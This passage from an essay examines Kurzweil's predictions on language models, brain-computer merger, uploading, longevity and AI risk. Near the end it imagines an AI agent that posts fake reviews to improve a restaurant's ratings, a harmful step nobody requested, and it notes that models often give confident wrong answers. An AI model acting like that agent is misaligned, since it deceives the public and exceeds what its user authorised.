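Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) presented two public demonstrations of this technology in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*. Semantris was a word-association game. Talk to Books answered questions with sentences from more than 100,000 books, though its makers warned that a good match could still be out of context. At 300 pages a book, the collection had about 30 million pages, well short of Watson's 200 million and about a thousandth of what Kurzweil had planned. Google Research's *Semantic Experiences* now describes Talk to Books in the past tense.

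Kurzweil's team did not invent the transformer. Cer and colleagues credit it to Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, who published it in 2017. His team did not lead the development of large language models either, but he had some part in it. *LaMDA* (Cohen, Butryna and colleagues, 2022) lists him among its dozens of authors and describes a transformer with up to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. LaMDA powered the first version of Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. By 2024 Kurzweil's title at Google was "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary", according to an MIT Technology Review events page, and his publisher's biography gives the same title. The title suggests an adviser more than the head of an engineering team.

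### Learning by prediction

LaMDA comes much closer to the reading project of 2014. Its training text had 1.56 trillion words, or about three billion pages at 500 words each. Google's engineers trained it to predict every next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, as described in Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a blog post about the model. For a text of tokens w₁, w₂, and so on, such training reduces the error

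L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

A language model might be trained on the text "John sold his red Volvo to Mary. The car now belongs to Mary." To predict the last word, the model assigns a probability to each word that could follow. If it gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the error (using natural logarithms); if it gives 0.9, the word adds only 0.11. Training changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with other text.

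The model is never explicitly taught what a sale is. It could do well on this example with a shortcut, such as naming the last person mentioned, but that fails on "Mary bought the red Volvo from John", where the last person is the seller. Across billions of sentences about people buying, insuring and complaining about things, keeping track of buyer and seller reduces the error more than any such shortcut. Training may still not find the better method, so a fair test needs sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Current models handle both versions of the sale easily.

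So computers did learn what Kurzweil wanted Watson to know, and they learned it mostly from reading, as he had hoped.

### Lanier's objection

Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", told Dowd that engineers were pretending to invent a brain when all they had was "a giant mash-up of real brains". His example was machine translation, which took matching phrases from the work of human translators. The translators received nothing for it, and he thought the same could happen to doctors. His claims about understanding and fairness could each be true without the other.

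His account of translation fitted the phrase-matching systems of the time, which neural networks began to replace soon afterwards. People learn a language from other people, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand it. Language models also learn by imitation, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge of their own model in *LaMDA*. The important question is whether a model can combine what it has learned to reach something that was not in the text.

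Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence that it can in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They examined the internal workings of one of Anthropic's models as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before answering Austin, the model formed a representation of Texas, which the question had not mentioned. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. Inferring from a sale that something has a new owner takes the same kind of unstated step. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it cannot show that models always work like this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is even harder to explain as a mash-up, since there was no earlier proof to copy.

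Kurzweil had anticipated part of this in 2001, when he argued that pattern recognition was the heart of human intelligence and that self-organising programs could behave in ways their designers had not foreseen. He also accused Lanier of assuming, rather than showing, that a computer could never be as subtle as a brain. The accusation seems fair as far as computers' abilities are concerned.

A better argument for Lanier's side is that models often answer when they do not know. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the share it answers wrongly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..."). In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..."). Overall error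 rates are lower because these figures exclude questions answered correctly. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest is wrong on about 12% of all questions.

If asked who owned the red Volvo before John, a careful reader would say they can't tell from the sentence. Training a model only to continue text does little to teach it that answer, because a plausible name is often a good prediction. But all four models learned by predicting text, and their rates range from 4% to 59%. This suggests that developers can largely train models not to guess, so guessing seems a poor reason to deny that models understand what they read.

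Lanier's claim about fairness has held up better. Smart Reply, for example, learned from Gmail users' messages. Google protected their privacy by encrypting the emails and letting engineers see only aggregated statistics, but it didn't pay them. Henderson and colleagues thanked the users in their acknowledgements. In 2014 a Slashdot reader had already guessed that Google was working through everyone's email, and asked what it would be used for.

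In 2001, Kurzweil answered worries about inequality by saying that technologies soon become "almost free". Low prices help the people who use a translation program but not the translators whose work trained it, who may well lose business to a nearly free competitor.

American courts have since given some contributors a little of what Lanier wanted. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no payment. He also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion for the piracy, about $3,000 a book, but the ruling gave authors nothing for the books the company had bought and scanned.

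A company could pay everyone whose text it used, but the sums would be small. If it divided $1 billion equally among the 1.56 trillion words that trained LaMDA, the author of a 100,000-word book would get about $64. That would not replace a translator's lost income, and Lanier complained as much about lost work as about unpaid text.

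## Merging with machines, longer lives and the fear of losing control

The Observer interview raised the hope that many people now alive would never have to die. Kurzweil bases that hope on several technologies that are easy to confuse, though any one could work without the others. A brain-computer interface connects a living brain to a machine, but its user still dies when the body does. Mind uploading would copy the working structure of a brain into a computer, where the mind would run without the body. Life extension keeps the body alive and requires no link to a computer.

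In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from his latest book, Kurzweil expects a sequence of technologies to extend life. Better drugs and nutrition would keep people alive until the 2030s, when microscopic robots in the blood would take over the work of failing organs. The robots would keep people alive until the mid-2040s, when people could back up their minds like computer files. If one technology came late, people would have to survive longer on the one before it.

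### Connecting the brain to a computer

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud, and these computers would work as extra layers of neurons. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), he thinks people will then be unable to tell whether an idea came from the brain or the computer.

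The Week's report of the interview added a much older forecast that by 2030 scientists would finish reverse-engineering the human brain and machine intelligence would merge with our own. Kurzweil had made this forecast in connection with *Human Body Version 2.0* (2003). Wood's *Timescales for Human Body Version 2.0* (2009) quotes that work's abstract in full, including a forecast that tiny robots will replace our organs. Lush took reverse-engineering to mean working out what every part of the brain does, and how and why. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) describes the more modest aim of simulating the brain on computers, but neither looks likely by 2030.

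In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*. Google, the research centre HHMI Janelia and their partners made the map. It covers 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

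A wiring map also leaves out most of what each neuron does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that nobody had recorded every signal from nearly every neuron in any animal's whole brain while it was working. Nobody can yet work out how neurons behave from their wiring alone.

Mapping has become cheaper, as Kurzweil would expect, but slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a worm's nervous system, in 1986, and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. The cost has therefore halved about every five years on average, whereas Kurzweil says computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. AI already does much of the tracing and could lower the cost much faster, but four years is very little time for it to fall far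 enough. Scientists would also still have to explain what they had mapped. Computing has kept pace, and engineers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons.

Brain implants have reached more patients since Lush described a paralysed woman steering a robot arm. By September 2025, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in twelve people with severe paralysis, who use it to control computers. The device has 1,024 electrodes and detects the movements they intend to make. Kurzweil's merger would also require signals to travel from machines to the brain. Today's devices that do this, such as cochlear implants for deaf people, deliver sensations rather than thoughts.

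Some of what Kurzweil wanted has arrived without surgery. The Week quoted him on a search engine that would follow everything people read, wrote, said and heard, and supply a forgotten actor's name before they asked for it. A phone with a microphone and a language model can do much of that. For a healthy person, the gain from brain surgery would therefore be a faster connection to a machine they can already talk to, so many people may not want it even if the technology works.

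### Would an uploaded copy be you?

Uploading requires far more detail about the brain than an interface does. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil proposed recording the position, connections and chemical contents of every neuron, which would take thousands of trillions of bytes, and recreating them in a computer. Engineers would have to understand how neurons work locally, but not how the whole brain produces thought. He expected robots in the bloodstream to do the scanning by around 2030, and called that estimate conservative. In *Partisan Review*, Kurzweil (2000) imagined a computer running a copy of his own brain in 2035, about ten years earlier than he now expects such backups.

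Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only matches its outward behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would remember it or admit that it could not. Kurzweil hopes to recreate his father with AI, but nobody scanned his father's brain, so the recreation would have the same problem as the diary model.

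Even a perfect emulation might not be conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the finished upload would be conscious. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on biology can reply that the person's reports prove nothing, because the devices are designed to produce the same reports whether or not the person is conscious.

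A conscious copy of a person might still be somebody else. Kurzweil notes that the body keeps replacing its matter, and compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows around rocks. If a person is a pattern, then gradually replacing neurons with artificial ones that do the same job should be harmless. He would still feel like himself after each small operation, through the last replacement, and his friends would agree. As evidence that such parts could work, he cites a San Diego experiment in which electronic neurons were added to a network of lobster neurons and the combined network behaved like a purely biological one.

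He then argues against his own position. Suppose somebody scans him in his sleep and makes a working copy. In the morning he is still in bed, so the copy is not him, and he would object if anyone offered to dispose of his old body. Killing him would not turn the copy into him. But gradual replacement also ends with an artificial Ray and no biological one, so it seems to kill him too. And since our bodies replace their atoms anyway, perhaps everyone is constantly dying and being replaced by a lookalike. Kurzweil published this puzzle, without solving it, in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) and in much the same words in *Who am I + What am I* (2023).

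The weak step is the claim that the two procedures are equivalent because they end the same way. A library that replaces its worn-out books one by one is still the same library a century later, but a second library with identical books is a different one, even if the first burns down. By this reasoning, a person could survive gradual replacement and die in a scanner. It is unclear how gradual the replacement must be, though, because it seems odd that somebody would survive if surgeons took a year and die if they took a second.

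Chalmers is inclined to think that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain, which seems wise. The question also matters for Kurzweil's plan, because restoring a backup after death is copying, which the argument from gradual replacement does not support. Kurzweil concedes in the 2024 extract that whether a backup would really restore the person is a philosophical question, not a scientific one.

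### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil objects when interviewers say that he promises eternal life. He told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that he is predicting longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. In his 2024 book, he predicts that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach it by around 2030. By June 2026 he was giving the date as 2032, according to Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026).

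Kurzweil estimates that people now get back four months for every year they live. At that rate, someone with 20 years of expected life left would lose eight months of it each year and live another 30 years. If the gain instead started at four months in 2024 and grew by one month every year, it would reach twelve in 2032. The same person would lose eight months in 2024, seven in 2025 and so on down to one in 2031, a total of three years. They would start 2032 with 17 expected years left, and that figure would stay at 17 as long as medicine kept adding twelve months a year.

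They could still die. A person whose remaining life expectancy stayed at 17 years would have roughly the same death rate as an American of about 70, around 2% a year. At that rate, half of any group would die within 34 years.

Four months a year is a generous estimate of what medicine adds now. It is close to the gain in rich countries during the twentieth century, when life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years, or 3.6 months a year. But much of that rise came from saving children, which adds nothing to the life of somebody who is already 70. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing populations, and colleagues examined data from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy at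 birth rose by about six and a half years, or 2.7 months a year, and the gains were slowing.

The figures for older people are worse for Kurzweil. Between 1990 and 2019, the remaining life expectancy of Americans aged 65 rose by about two and a half years, or one month a year. US life expectancy at birth was about 79 years in 2014, when the interview appeared, and about 79 again in 2024, after falling steeply in the pandemic and then recovering.

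Olshansky and colleagues conclude that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself. Kurzweil could accept this, because he expects AI to do that. Past trends therefore cannot refute him, and the argument depends on how quickly a treatment for ageing could be developed and shown to work. His favourite personal example, an artificial pancreas that measures his blood sugar and gives him insulin, does little to support his case, because it manages his diabetes but does not slow his ageing.

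His better argument is that by the end of the 2020s, simulations of the body will produce some of the key evidence on a drug's safety and effects in hours instead of years. But doctors would have to check such a simulator against real patients before trusting it, and the effect of a drug that slows ageing takes years to show up in death rates. A trial that began today would have about five years before 2032. Kurzweil's forecasts about biology have also been weaker than those about software. The 2032 date looks very unlikely, even if AI soon finds a drug that works.

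### Extension or rival?

Dowd's column contrasted Kurzweil's optimism with Musk's alarm. Musk had told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them, and he pointed out that the people who built the machines in *The Terminator* had not expected them to turn evil. The Fiscal Times' *2029* reported that later in 2014 he said AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon".

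Kurzweil argues that AI will become an extension of people rather than their rival. Once people do part of their thinking with AI, he says, the two will no longer be separate sides with separate aims. Musk has come some way towards this view. He helped found Neuralink in 2016, partly so that people could keep up with AI by joining with it.

However, Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the merger only with the Singularity, in 2045. For up to 16 years, machines at least as capable as people would exist separately from them, and safety would have to come from something other than the merger. Early interfaces in the 2030s might shorten the wait for some people, but according to the cover of his 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent in that decade too.

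Merging would also not ensure that the machine part shared the person's goals. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), he writes that the artificial part of our thinking will grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, and asks where human decision-making will be then. Suppose the two parts were equal in 2035 and the artificial one doubled every sixteen months. By 2045 it would be about 180 times larger, and the brain would do about half of one per cent of the thinking. If the artificial part pursued different goals, connecting it to the brain would only give it more power over the person. People would therefore need to know that an AI was safe before merging with it, and could not rely on the merger to make it safe.

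Kurzweil also relies on safeguards other than the merger. In December 2014 he replied to Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in TIME's *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that AI was in the hands of a billion or two people, rather than one or two, and that there was still time to draw up rules, as biologists had done for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. He is more worried in his 2024 essay, where he warns that people will not fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, and that military rivalry could lead developers to neglect safety. He recommends research on getting an AI to report everything relevant it knows, instead of what it thinks people want to hear. Many safety researchers share these concerns, and Kurzweil accepts in his book that human survival is at stake.

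His reasons for optimism are less convincing. More than a billion people now use AI, as he foresaw, but using a chatbot gives them no say in how a company trains it. He expects the market to reward beneficial AI, and he is encouraged that the world has avoided nuclear war. But AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might act without a person deciding to use it.

An AI agent could take harmful steps that nobody asked for. Suppose a restaurant owner told one to improve the restaurant's ratings, and it posted fake reviews. If the owner separately asked it whether fake reviews were wrong, it might well answer yes. This possibility poses a problem for the research that Kurzweil recommends, because a model could report all the information it had and still do the wrong thing.

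In the 2024 essay, Kurzweil writes that it is very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. He is more hopeful about governments, and cites the 28 countries that pledged to prioritise safe AI at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But he adds that much will depend on how governments carry these measures out. Even well-designed limits would face the arms race he warned about, since any company or army that ignored them could gain an advantage over those that complied.
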